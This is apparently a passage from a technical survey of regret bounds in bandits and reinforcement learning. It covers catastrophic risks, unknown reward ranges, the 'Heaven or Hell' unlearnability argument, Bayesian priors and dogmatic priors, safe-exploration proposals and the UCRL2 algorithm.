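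A later version of the model does without separate phases, and an adversary picks the rewards and risks at each step. Rewards lie in $[0,1]$, so payoffs range from $-1/\tau$ to 1, and applying Exp3 directly would put an unacceptable factor of $1/\tau$ in its regret. Instead, the learner picks an action and then flips a biased coin. On heads it explores, which means that it sees the action's reward and risk but receives no payoff. On tails it deploys the action and receives the payoff without seeing it. The substitute payoff is

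$$S_t(i) \;=\; R_t(i)-\min\left\{\frac{C_t(i)}{\tau},\,z\right\},$$

and the learner explores with a probability of at least $C_t(i)/(z\tau)$, or 1 if that is smaller. If the true penalty exceeds the cap $z$, the learner is therefore certain to explore, and it never deploys the action on that step. With $z=T^{1/6}$ and a minimum exploration rate of $T^{-1/6}$, the regret and the number of exploration steps are both of order $T^{5/6}$ with high probability, whatever $\tau$ is. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,150 for 10,000 steps. It is much worse than $\sqrt{T}$, but vastly better than a bound with a factor of $10^{20}$.

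To explore at the right rate, the learner needs an overestimate of each risk before it decides whether to deploy. These overestimates provide most of the protection. Whenever the learner deploys, they keep the risk on that step at or below $z\tau$, which is about $4.6\times10^{-20}$ for a run of 10,000 steps. The regret bound alone would not imply such a limit. The sum of the overestimates can exceed the sum of the true risks by only a constant factor, or the learner would explore too often.

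The other assumptions are just as demanding. Some action must be harmless on every step, although the learner need not know which. A self-driving car in traffic may have no such action, since stopping can itself cause a crash. Exploration must also have no real consequences. Carey points out that this assumption fails if an AI system can escape its training simulation, and describes the first model's requirements as "very tricky to meet".

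### When the learner does not know the range

Dividing rewards by $W$ is easy only when $W$ is known. Hadiji and Stoltz simulated the effect of using a wrong value. They ran the UCB algorithm with various assumed reward scales on ten actions for 100,000 steps, 300 times per setting. When the assumed scale was too large, UCB chose almost at random. When it was a hundred times too small, UCB explored too little and often kept choosing a bad action. In both cases, regret grew in proportion to the number of steps.

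A learner can avoid this by estimating the range as it goes. Hadiji and Stoltz's own algorithm, AHB, does so and has an expected regret of at most

$$7W\sqrt{TK\ln K}+10\,W K\ln K .$$

For two actions and 10,000 steps, this is about $838\,W$, compared with $309\,W$ for Exp3 with a known range. Not knowing the range therefore raises the worst-case bound by less than a factor of three here. An algorithm that adapts to the range doesn't need $W$ in advance, but its regret bound still scales with $W$.

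Not knowing the range increases regret more in easier environments. When the range is known, UCB has regret of order $\ln T$ in each fixed environment and of about $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that no learner can achieve both when the range is unknown. If a learner that doesn't know the range has worst-case regret of at most $W\,\Phi(T)$, its regret in any fixed environment with an inferior action must grow at least as fast as $T/\Phi(T)$. So a learner whose worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ also has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in every such environment.

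The proof relies on the possibility that an action has a large reward too rare for the learner to have seen. Suppose an action's average reward is 0.1 below the best action's. If the action is changed so that one pull in a thousand gives 200 more than its original average, its average rises by 0.2 and it becomes the best action. A learner can't distinguish the two versions without pulling the action about a thousand times, and if the maximum reward is unknown, there could always be a rarer and larger one. To guard against every such case, a learner has to keep returning to actions that look poor.

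The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the *top* of the range. Hadiji and Stoltz show that if the top is known and the bottom is not, $\ln T$ rates in fixed environments are possible again, and so is a worst-case bound of order $W\sqrt{KT}$. A learner that has abandoned an action doesn't need to return to it to check for very low rewards, since finding them would only confirm the decision. Not knowing how large losses can be therefore has little effect on the growth rate, but losses that are actually large still increase the regret.

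The latest work comes close to removing the price in growth rate. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, confirm that an unknown range rules out logarithmic regret, and then get as near to it as one likes. Their algorithm, EL-F, keeps a schedule $g(t)$ that grows faster than $\ln t$, perhaps only slightly. Whenever some action has had fewer than $g(t)$ pulls, EL-F takes the action with the fewest. Its expected regret is at most

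$$g(T)\sum_i \Delta_i + C,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average amount lost by taking action $i$ instead of the best one, and $C$ depends on the environment but not on $T$. EL-F also does well on the problem of unlucky runs: the probability of a regret far beyond the first term falls faster than any power of the excess.

The gaps $\Delta_i$ and the constant still depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose that one action loses a million units on one pull in a thousand, so that its gap is about 1,000. With $g(t)=(\ln t)^2$, the schedule requires about 85 pulls of every action in 10,000 steps, including this one. Those pulls lose about 85,000 units in expectation, more than eight times all the ordinary reward available.

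### Typical losses and the worst loss

The argument so far that the factor $W$ is unavoidable relies on rather strange environments. In the two-lever proof from the previous section, the levers give a reward on about a quarter of pulls. If the reward range is stretched to a width of one million, the other three quarters of pulls become disasters. Every policy then has about 7,500 disasters in 10,000 steps and loses about 7.5 billion units, of which the learner's regret of 6 million is a small part. Much better bounds might be possible in environments where disasters are rare.

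This hope is partly justified. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) studies rewards that have no fixed range but whose typical size is limited. In the simplest case, the average squared reward is at most $u$. If the learner knows $u$, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{uKT}$, up to logarithmic factors, so $\sqrt{u}$ takes the place of $W$. For a disaster of a million units that happens on one pull in a million, $\sqrt{u}$ is about 1,000. The multiplier is a thousand times smaller because the disaster is rare, but the learner still loses a million units each time it happens.

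However, someone has to know how rare and how large the disasters are. Genalti and Metelli stress that these quantities are the hardest to learn from limited data. They find that a learner that doesn't know $u$ faces a trade-off much like the one for an unknown range. If its regret must grow at the same rate in the worst case as in fixed environments, the best achievable rate is $T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 steps, $T^{2/3}$ is about 460, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$, and the worst-case bound also multiplies $T^{2/3}$ by $\sqrt{u}$.

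Another approach replaces the range with the variance that actually occurs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do this in an easier setting than a bandit, in which the learner sees the payoffs of all $N$ actions after each step. Let $V$ be the sum, over all steps, of the variance in payoff that results from the learner's random choice among actions. Let $E$ be the largest difference between two actions' payoffs on any single step. Without knowing either quantity in advance, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieve an expected regret of at most

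$$4\sqrt{V\ln N}+4E\ln N+6E .$$

With two actions, 10,000 steps and payoffs that stay within $[0,1]$, $V$ is at most 2,500 and the bound is at most about 175. This holds even if disasters were possible, provided that none occurs under either action. Now suppose exactly one million-unit disaster occurs, under one of the two actions, on a step when the learner chooses each action with equal probability. The first term becomes about 1.7 million and the two terms in $E$ add about 8.8 million. The total of roughly 10.4 million is far below the 175 million that the formula would give if million-unit differences could occur on every step, but it is still about a thousand times the maximum total ordinary reward over the 10,000 steps.

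No refinement can remove the dependence on $E$. As with the two levers in the previous section, the learner may have at least an even chance of starting with the wrong action. If that mistake loses $E$ and the two actions are identical afterwards, its expected regret is at least $E/2$, even though it sees every payoff. Accounting for variance tightens the bound on the regret that comes from telling similar actions apart over many steps, but not on the regret from a first disaster that comes without warning.

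The same pattern appears in MDPs. Chen and Zhang observe that variance-based bounds for bandits and MDPs generally assume a known limit on the losses and contain a start-up term that grows with this limit and dominates when the limit is large. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) work out how large such a term has to be. In an MDP, a disaster may be landing in a bad state rather than receiving one bad reward, so the relevant quantity is the *span*, the most that the starting state can change an optimal policy's total reward over the long run.

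The main term in Zamir and colleagues' bound depends on how random the transitions are. If they are not random, this term vanishes and regret hardly grows with $T$. But a term proportional to the span remains, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable. If the learner doesn't know the span in advance, this term must grow with the square of the span. For a span of 50 full-range rewards, the factor is then 2,500 instead of 50.

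### Clipping

Clipping the rewards lowers the bound by counting any loss beyond some limit as equal to the limit. If we treat every reward below −10 as −10, the width of the range falls from about a million to 11, and Exp3's bound over 10,000 steps falls from 309 million to about 3,400, but the smaller bound applies only to the clipped rewards.

Clipping can be a legitimate step inside an algorithm. In Taylor's models, the cap never affects an action that the learner would deploy. Chen and Zhang's algorithm also clips losses, at twice the largest loss it has seen so far, to keep its calculations stable when the scale is unknown. Regret is still measured on the full losses, so the proof has to account for the clipped part. It can do this because the algorithm always gives every action some chance of being chosen, so an action can't keep producing losses above the limit for long before the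 learner sees one and raises the limit. The final bound is proportional to the largest true loss, just as it would be without clipping.

Clipping becomes a problem when the regret itself is calculated from clipped rewards. Suppose that a safe action always gives 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 except on one pull in a thousand, when it gives −1,000,000. The risky action's true average is about −999. With rewards clipped at −10, its average becomes 0.989, so the comparison policy takes it on every step. A learner that also takes it on every step has zero clipped regret, but over 10,000 steps it receives the −1,000,000 reward about ten times, and its true regret is about 10 million.

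A looser limit would have avoided this mistake. With a limit of −500, the risky action's clipped average drops just below 0.5 and the ranking is correct again. But if the disaster were a hundred times rarer and the risky action still had a true average of about −9, the limit would have to be about −50,000 for the clipped averages to rank it below the safe action. Rarer disasters therefore require a wider reward range, which makes the regret bound larger.

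## Why no learner can match a good policy in every environment

In a bandit, the learner can choose again after any mistake. But if a single action can determine all later rewards, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. A class of two environments is enough to prove this.

### Two environments

In environments A and B, the learner's first action alone determines its reward on every step. In environment A, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and action 2 leads to a reward of 0. In environment B, these rewards are swapped. The learner knows all this, but not which environment it is in.

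It has seen nothing before its first action, so it must take action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both environments. The best policy for either environment earns $T$, which gives

$$R_T(\pi,A) = (1-p)\,T, \qquad R_T(\pi,B) = p\,T .$$

The two regrets add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Choosing $p=1/2$ makes both equal to $T/2$, and no other choice has a better worst case. Over 10,000 steps, this worst-case regret is 5,000 units.

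If the rewards have a range of width $W$, the worst-case regret is at least $W\,T/2$, by the rescaling argument of the previous section. For a width of one million and 10,000 steps, this is at least 5 billion units, whereas Exp3 guarantees at most 309 million in a bandit with the same range. Exp3's average regret per step eventually falls as the run gets longer, but here the worst-case average remains at least $W/2$.

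In the lower bound for bandits, the learner needed thousands of pulls to tell two similar levers apart. Here the learner can identify the environment from its first reward, but by then it can no longer use the information, so a better statistical method or a faster computer would not help. More actions make the problem worse. If only one of $K$ actions leads to the good rewards, and the class has an environment for each possibility, then in at least one environment the learner picks the right action with probability at most $1/K$. Its regret there is at least $(1-1/K)\,T$, or 9,000 units for ten actions and 10,000 steps.

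Leike uses this example to show that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, and credits the example to Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Hutter had used it five years earlier in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where the first output decides "whether you go to heaven" or to hell. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They describe the same dilemma for any untried action, which the learner can't neglect because it might lead to paradise but can't risk because it might lead to disaster.

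In a bandit, the same first mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. If one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, a learner that starts with the wrong lever switches after one step. It learns exactly as much from its first reward as it would in Heaven or Hell, and the only difference is that the better action is still available on the second step.

### A certain middling outcome

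If both environments also have a third action that leads to a reward of 0.5 on every step, taking it gives a total reward of $T/2$ for certain, and so a regret of $T/2$ in both A and B. A fair coin flip between actions 1 and 2 also has an expected regret of $T/2$ in both, although it gives the best possible outcome half the time and the worst the other half.

Expected regret can't tell these two policies apart. Suppose the learner takes the three actions with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Then

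$$R_T(\pi,A) = \left(p_2+\tfrac{1}{2}p_3\right)T, \qquad R_T(\pi,B) = \left(p_1+\tfrac{1}{2}p_3\right)T .$$

The sum is still $T$ for every policy, so the worst case is still at least $T/2$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a policy *minimax optimal* if it minimizes the maximum regret over a class of models. By that standard, the certain outcome, the coin flip and every mixture of the two are equally good.

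If the third action pays 0.49 instead of 0.5, its regret over 10,000 steps is 5,100 units, against an expected 5,000 for the coin flip. A learner that minimizes its worst-case expected regret will then choose the coin flip, accepting an even chance of getting nothing in order to raise its expected total from 4,900 to 5,000. A high-probability bound would be lower for the third action. With a permitted failure probability of 1%, it would limit regret to 5,100 for that action and 10,000 for the coin flip.

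This indifference to risk is a property of expected values in general. One can defend it if the rewards were chosen to reflect preferences between gambles, as in the standard theory of expected utility. There, a reward of 0.5 means an outcome exactly as good as an even chance of 1 or 0, so anyone who prefers that outcome to the gamble has assigned it too low a number. Rewards that count something, such as the number of patients cured, may not reflect such preferences.

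### Which classes are learnable

A class of environments is learnable, in Leike's sense, if one learner, which may depend on the horizon, has sublinear regret in every member. Learnability is therefore a property of a class, not of a single environment. The class containing only A is learnable, because the learner that always takes action 1 has zero regret in it. The class containing only B is also learnable, but the class containing both is not.

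Bandits with $K$ actions and rewards in $[0,1]$ form a learnable class, since Exp3's regret bound grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. A simpler learner would also work: it could take the action with the best average so far and try the others at random, less and less often. The averages become accurate because the learner never stops trying each action. Each trial loses at most 1 and doesn't affect later rewards, so if the share of steps spent on trials shrinks to zero, the average loss per step does too.

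Adding environments to an unlearnable class cannot make it learnable. The class of all environments is therefore unlearnable, because it includes both A and B. So is the class of all environments that a computer program can simulate, since a short program can simulate either one. If the environments in a class can be listed and every finite subset is learnable, the whole class is learnable too, because the learner can prepare for more of the list as the horizon grows. An unlearnable class of this kind therefore always contains a finite subset that is unlearnable.

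A class can be learnable even if every environment in it contains a trap. Suppose that A and B also contain a sign that shows which action leads to Heaven, and that reading it takes 100 steps without reward. A learner that reads the sign first has a regret of 100 in both environments, however long the horizon, so the class is learnable. Without such a sign, learning requires either excluding environments like A and B from the class, for example by assuming that every mistake can be undone, or giving the learner outside information, for example from a mentor.

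Conversely, a class without traps can be learnable but still too hard in practice. In the later paper *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes environments in which exactly one of $N$ possible outputs earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The learner can only try outputs one at a time, so in some environment it makes $N-1$ mistakes before it finds the right one. If the outputs are passwords of 60 binary digits, $N$ is about $10^{18}$, and at a million tries per second the search could take more than 36,000 years. Regret is still sublinear, but only because the horizon eventually becomes much longer than the search.

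Kosoy also points out that whether there is a trap can depend on how one describes the uncertainty. In a single environment, a fair coin tossed out of sight on the first step could decide which action leads to Heaven. Every policy, even the best, would then earn $T/2$ on average and so have zero regret. Yet the learner's prospects would be the same as if it faced A or B with equal probability, where its average regret would be $T/2$. Regret includes losses from not knowing which environment the learner is in, but not losses from randomness within an environment.

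### Weaker standards

Since no learner can have sublinear regret in both A and B, one could use a weaker criterion. Hutter proposes counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, by comparing each of the learner's actions with what an informed agent would do from the same position. In Heaven or Hell, the learner makes at most one wrong decision, because all actions in Hell are equally good. Hutter considers this criterion fairer, since "one shouldn't blame somebody too much" for a single wrong decision made with too little information.

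A related standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the learner's expected future reward to approach the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. Leike proves that a form of Thompson sampling meets this standard on average in any countable class of environments. But the standard does not require a learner to avoid traps. A learner already in Hell meets it, and a learner outside Hell may have to enter it to meet the standard, because an untried action that looks like a trap might lead to something better. Leike concludes that in classes with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or is not asymptotically optimal. If a learner has to try 100 new actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being a trap, it has about a 37% chance of avoiding every trap.

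### The difference from "no free lunch"

This result is different from the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems. Under those theorems, if every problem counts equally, all learning or search methods perform equally well on average, because an advantage on some problems is offset by a disadvantage on others.

That kind of theorem is compatible with a strong regret bound. Consider every possible table of 0-or-1 rewards for two levers over 10,000 steps, and give each table equal weight. Each pull then gives 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the learner has seen before, so Exp3 and a learner that always pulls the left lever have the same expected total reward, 5,000 units, as does every other learner. But Exp3's expected regret relative to the better lever is at most 309 units on *every* table, while the always-left learner's regret is 10,000 units on the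 table where the right lever always gives 1 and the left always gives 0.

The Heaven or Hell argument requires only two environments and one irreversible choice, not an average over all problems. A and B are both extremely simple and differ only in which action is which, so simplicity gives a learner almost no reason to prefer one to the other. The usual answer to "no free lunch", that real problems have patterns and a learner can do well by expecting simple ones, therefore does not help here.

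### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would object to treating A and B alike, because someone choosing between two doors usually has some idea of what is behind them. On this view, the learner should start from a prior over the environments and choose the policy with the highest expected reward under it. This is the policy $i$ that maximizes $\sum_j R_{i,j}\,p_j$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the total reward of policy $i$ in environment $j$ and $p_j$ is the prior probability of environment $j$. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) argues for this rule from principles of rational choice.

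Suppose that A has a probability of 90% and B of 10%. A learner that takes action 1 with probability $p$ has an expected regret of

$$0.9\,(1-p)\,T + 0.1\,p\,T \;=\; (0.9-0.8\,p)\,T ,$$

which is smallest at $p=1$. The best choice is therefore to take action 1 for certain, with an expected regret of $0.1\,T$. Over 10,000 steps, the learner expects 9,000 units, compared with 5,000 from the action that pays 0.5.

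An advantage of this rule is that it gives an answer in every class, learnable or not. It also accounts for the value of information. If reading the sign takes 100 steps, the learner reads it first, because that yields a certain 9,900 units, compared with an expected 9,000 from acting at once. With a horizon of only 500 steps, the learner acts at once, because reading the sign would leave 400 units, compared with an expected 450.

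A Bayesian learner also gives up nothing where learning is possible, as long as its prior covers the right class. Hutter argues that an agent "cannot be blamed for failing" at tasks that no policy can solve, and reports that if any policy does well throughout a class, the Bayesian one does too. The reason is short. Let $w_\mu$ be the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$, let $\pi_B$ be the Bayesian policy, and let $\pi$ be any other learner. The Bayesian policy has the lowest possible average regret, so

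$$w_\mu\,R_T(\pi_B,\mu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,R_T(\pi_B,\nu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,R_T(\pi,\nu) .$$

If $\pi$ has sublinear regret in every environment of the class, the right-hand side is sublinear, and so is the regret of $\pi_B$ in $\mu$. The bound is looser by a factor of $1/w_\mu$, which equals the number of environments if all are equally likely.

Over short horizons, the Bayesian policy can do far better than a standard learning algorithm. In one of Leike's examples, a learner faces 1,001 levers. The first is known to give a reward of 0.999 every time. One of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayesian policy stays on the first lever and has a regret of 1. Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the one that gives 1, which takes about 500 tries on average, so its regret is roughly 500.

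The Bayesian rule does not limit the loss in any particular environment. With the 90/10 prior, the learner loses all $T$ units if B is the true environment. It would choose a guaranteed intermediate reward over action 1 only if that reward exceeded 0.9 per step.

### Where the prior comes from

In Heaven or Hell, the learner's choice depends entirely on its prior. Changing the probabilities from 90/10 to 10/90 reverses the best action, and the learner gets no evidence that could correct a mistaken prior before it acts. In ordinary statistical prediction, by contrast, two people with different priors come to agree as data accumulate.

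Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how serious an agent's dependence on its prior can be. They study AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent, whose prior covers all environments that a program can simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

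Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be the original mixture of all environments. Then define a new environment $\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives $\nu$ a relative weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a relative weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent then reasons as follows:

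1. While it follows $\pi$, both $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so no evidence ever shifts the weights between them.
2. Deviating earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 per step under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
3. As long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ per step from following $\pi$, it will therefore never deviate.

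With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to Hell. Suppose it faces two levers, where the first gives a reward of 1 on 2% of pulls and the second on 90%, and $\pi$ always pulls the first. The agent can stay on the first lever forever, because it expects about 0.02 per pull and believes it would probably lose even that by switching. This doesn't contradict Hutter's result on learnable classes, because the agent's prior includes environments with traps, and the risk of a trap keeps it from finding out that it is in a bandit.

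Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that such a prior is absurd, and that someone who really was 99% sure of going to Hell would be right not to experiment. Leike and Hutter agree that their priors are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a prior natural. One could require that the programming language behind it be easy to translate to and from some reference language. We would then have to say what makes the reference language natural. One of the two translations is also very short, since running the original language on the dogmatic one takes 7 extra bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

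The same behaviour can arise without a contrived prior. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might plausibly send it to Hell. This hypothesis is fairly simple, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it some weight. The agent may then never lift its arm, and so never learn that the hypothesis is false. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia".

One could force the agent to explore more, as the BayesExp algorithm does. BayesExp is asymptotically optimal in a weak sense whatever the programming language, but Leike and Hutter note that it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

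### Computing the best policy

Even with a sensible prior, finding the Bayesian policy may take too long. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy explains that when there are no traps and the prior is an explicit list of MDPs, an algorithm called PSRL runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and comes arbitrarily close to the optimal expected reward as the horizon grows. PSRL extends Thompson sampling to MDPs. It draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again.

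Kosoy reports that with traps, even approaching the optimum in this way is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe none exists. PSRL itself fails badly with the 90/10 prior. It draws A 90% of the time and takes action 1, and otherwise draws B and takes action 2, so it ends up in Hell with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9$, or 18%, compared with 10% for the Bayesian policy. PSRL never reads the sign, because an agent that knew which environment it was in would have no reason to spend 100 steps reading.

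### What to ask of an agent whose prior contains traps

Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, whose models of learning with catastrophes are discussed in the previous section, disagreed about what to conclude from this. Taylor proposed giving up on guarantees that hold in every environment in a broad class and relying on a good fixed prior, much as AIXI does. On this view, guarantees that require the agent to experiment are of little use for the largest decisions. Taylor argued that if an agent like PSRL assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, it will start one with a probability of 5% in each round of learning.

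Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard such a hypothesis first, or make it much less probable. The agent's initial policy would favor the likelier hypothesis that nuclear war is harmful, so it would lose value much faster under the other one. Kosoy also thought that a purely Bayesian definition doesn't explain why intelligent agents seem to do well in this world, since an agent that does well only on average over imaginary worlds might do badly in this one. Taylor answered that evolution tried many priors and kept those that worked. That would account for animals and people, but the designer of a new agent would still not know which prior to choose.

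Kosoy has since made several proposals for what to ask of an agent when its prior contains traps. One is to keep the Bayesian policy as the standard but ask only for a guaranteed approximation to it. A theorem would state how much of the optimal expected reward an efficient algorithm can secure, and a second theorem would state how much is possible for any efficient algorithm. To measure this, Kosoy suggests comparing the algorithm's improvement over some baseline policy with the improvement that the Bayesian policy achieves:

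$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{algorithm}}]-\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{baseline}}]}{\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{Bayes}}]-\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{baseline}}]} .$$

In Heaven or Hell with the 90/10 prior, the Bayesian policy averages 0.9 per step and PSRL averages 0.82. If the baseline is the action that gives a reward of 0.5, PSRL scores $(0.82 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5)$, or 80%. This kind of score measures average reward, so an agent could score high and still have a substantial chance of ending up in Hell.

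Another proposal, the *expanding safety envelope*, tries to keep the agent out of traps while it learns. It works in rounds:

1. Each hypothesis about the environment comes with a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. An action is safe if taking it loses nothing in the long run.
2. The agent experiments only with actions that are safe under every hypothesis it has not yet ruled out.
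3. What it observes rules out some hypotheses, which may add new actions to the set it knows to be safe.
4. It repeats this until it knows enough to act optimally or has nothing left to learn safely.

In plain Heaven or Hell, the agent has no safe way to begin. Action 1 is unsafe under B, action 2 is unsafe under A, and the action with reward 0.5 is unsafe because it forgoes a permanent reward of 1. But if there is a sign, reading it is safe under both hypotheses, because the 100 steps it takes are negligible over a long horizon. The agent reads it, rules out one environment, and then takes the action that leads to Heaven. Kosoy argues that one can check efficiently whether this procedure will succeed for a given prior, whereas deciding whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard. The main limitation is that a rich prior almost always contains some hypothesis under which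 a given action is harmful, so the agent can at best establish that an action is approximately safe.

The procedure is optimistic where trying an action risks little and pessimistic where it risks a lot. Many bandit algorithms, including UCB, are optimistic everywhere, because a learner that overestimates an action will soon get less reward than it expected and correct its estimate. In Heaven or Hell, an optimistic learner would take an untried action because it might lead to Heaven. If the action led to Hell instead, the learner would correct its estimate too late to avoid the loss.

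Kosoy has also tried to describe worlds in which an agent learns enough about each danger before it meets it. The agent would explore such a world in layers, and what it learned in each layer would make the next one safe to explore. Taylor doubted that the real world is like this, citing the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, which nobody could have understood without a great deal of earlier science. Kosoy acknowledged another problem, that assuming that the world has such layers may amount to little more than saying that the prior is learnable.

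### Outside the class

All of these approaches assume that the true environment is one the learner has prepared for. A regret bound guarantees nothing in any other environment, even one without traps. David Matolcsi shows this with a learner that has extremely low regret in every bandit but behaves absurdly in a simple non-bandit environment.

The learner has two actions and already knows that the good one always gives a reward of 1 and the bad one always gives 0. After each action it also observes a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its reward. It starts with the bad action and keeps taking it as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. As soon as the pattern breaks, it switches permanently to the good action.

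In a bandit, the probabilities of the two observations depend only on the current action, so they stay the same while the learner repeats the bad action. If each has probability 1/2, the learner always takes the bad action once, then a second time with probability 1/2, a third time with probability 1/4, and so on, for an average of 2 times. In the worst bandit for this learner, which gives a 0 about 73% of the time, the average is still only about 2.2. So its regret stays below 2.2 units over any horizon, far better than Exp3's bound of 309 for 10,000 steps.

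In an environment where the observations alternate regardless of its actions, the learner takes the bad action on all 10,000 steps and has a regret of 10,000. It starts with the information about which action is better, and it could switch at any step and earn 1 on every remaining step. The bound allows this behaviour because a long alternating sequence is so unlikely in any bandit that the learner's actions after one have almost no effect on its expected regret.

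A larger class of environments removes this particular failure but not the general problem. Consider the class of all environments with finitely many states in which every state remains reachable. A machine with two internal states can produce the alternating sequence, so a learner with low regret throughout this class has to deal with that sequence sensibly. But the learner could have the same flaw for another sequence, such as one with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1 and a 0 everywhere else. A short computer program can produce that sequence, but no environment in the class is likely to produce it for long.

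Matolcsi admits that the learner is contrived and that it is fair to ask why anyone would end up with it. A Bayesian policy would avoid this mistake if its prior included only environments in which actions do not affect observations, and gave every finite sequence of observations positive probability. Replacing the bad action with the good one would then raise the expected reward after any history, so the policy that maximizes expected reward would never take the bad action, even in an environment outside its prior. The argument fails if the prior allows actions to affect later observations, because an action that loses reward now might then bring a gain later.

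## The view that a regret bound is enough when mistakes can be undone

The Heaven or Hell argument relies on an action with permanent effects. Without such actions, a learner can achieve sublinear regret, which many reinforcement learning theorists consider a satisfactory guarantee.

The case for this view is that learning losses are one-off, so they become a smaller share of the total over time. A learner that loses 5,000 units while learning has lost half of the available reward after 10,000 steps, but only 0.5% after a million. It matters little whether the losses came all at once or gradually, because later reward makes up for them either way. If one loss of 300 units is worse than 300 losses of one unit, the fault lies in the rewards, which should have counted the large loss more heavily. The guarantee also holds in every environment in the class, including the hardest, even though the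 learner starts with almost no information.

### How a mistake can be undone

The simplest way to give a learner a second chance is to restart the environment. In the *episodic* setting, as Osband and Van Roy describe it, the state resets every $H$ steps to a starting state drawn from a fixed distribution, so a mistake affects only the rest of its episode. Suppose Heaven or Hell restarts every 100 steps. A learner that guesses wrong loses 100 units in the first episode and chooses correctly in all the others. If it guesses by flipping a coin, its expected regret is 50 units however long the run, compared with 5,000 units over 10,000 steps without restarts. The environment itself must restart. A learner in Hell stays there if only the analysis divides time into episodes, as in the alternative definition of regret that Kosoy describes.

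Many environments never restart. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the learner can get from every state to every other. They measure how long this takes by the *diameter* of the MDP:

$$D \;=\; \max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

For each pair of states, the minimum is the average travel time under the fastest policy, and $D$ is the largest of these times. A finite diameter means only that a way back exists. The learner may not know it and may follow policies that would never find it.

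Leike uses a weaker condition called *recoverability*, which also applies to environments that are not MDPs. It compares a learner that follows the best policy from the start with one that follows any policy, however bad, for $t$ steps and then switches to the best one. The gap between their expected future rewards, measured as discounted averages, must shrink to zero as $t$ grows. Suppose that undoing a mistake made at step $t$ takes up to $\ln t$ steps. No finite diameter covers every mistake, but if the learner looks about $\sqrt{t}$ steps ahead, recovery takes up at most about 9% of that horizon at step 10,000 and 1.4% at step one million. Leike proves that in recoverable environments, with suitable discounting, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret, so his form of Thompson sampling has sublinear regret there. The result gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how long the average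 loss takes to become small.

### How UCRL2 learns

A finite diameter does allow a definite rate. UCRL2, the algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues introduce, needs to know only the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$ and the permitted failure probability $\delta$. It repeats four steps:

1. From its records so far, it estimates the average reward of each action in each state, and the probability of each next state.
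2. It works out which MDPs are statistically plausible. If it has taken an action in some state $N$ times by step $t$, the average reward may differ from the estimate by up to $\sqrt{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)/(2N)}$. The transition probabilities may differ from their estimates by up to $\sqrt{14S\ln(2At/\delta)/N}$ in total.
3. Among all plausible MDPs, it looks for the one that allows the highest average reward, and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
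4. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it returns to the first step with the new data.

Researchers call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, and UCB applies the same principle to bandits. The true MDP is very probably among the plausible ones, so the average reward that UCRL2 predicts for its policy is at least about as high as the best policy's actual average reward. If the prediction is correct, the learner loses almost nothing, and if it is too high, the learner can correct it with the new data.

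With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

$$R_T \;\le\; 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)} .$$

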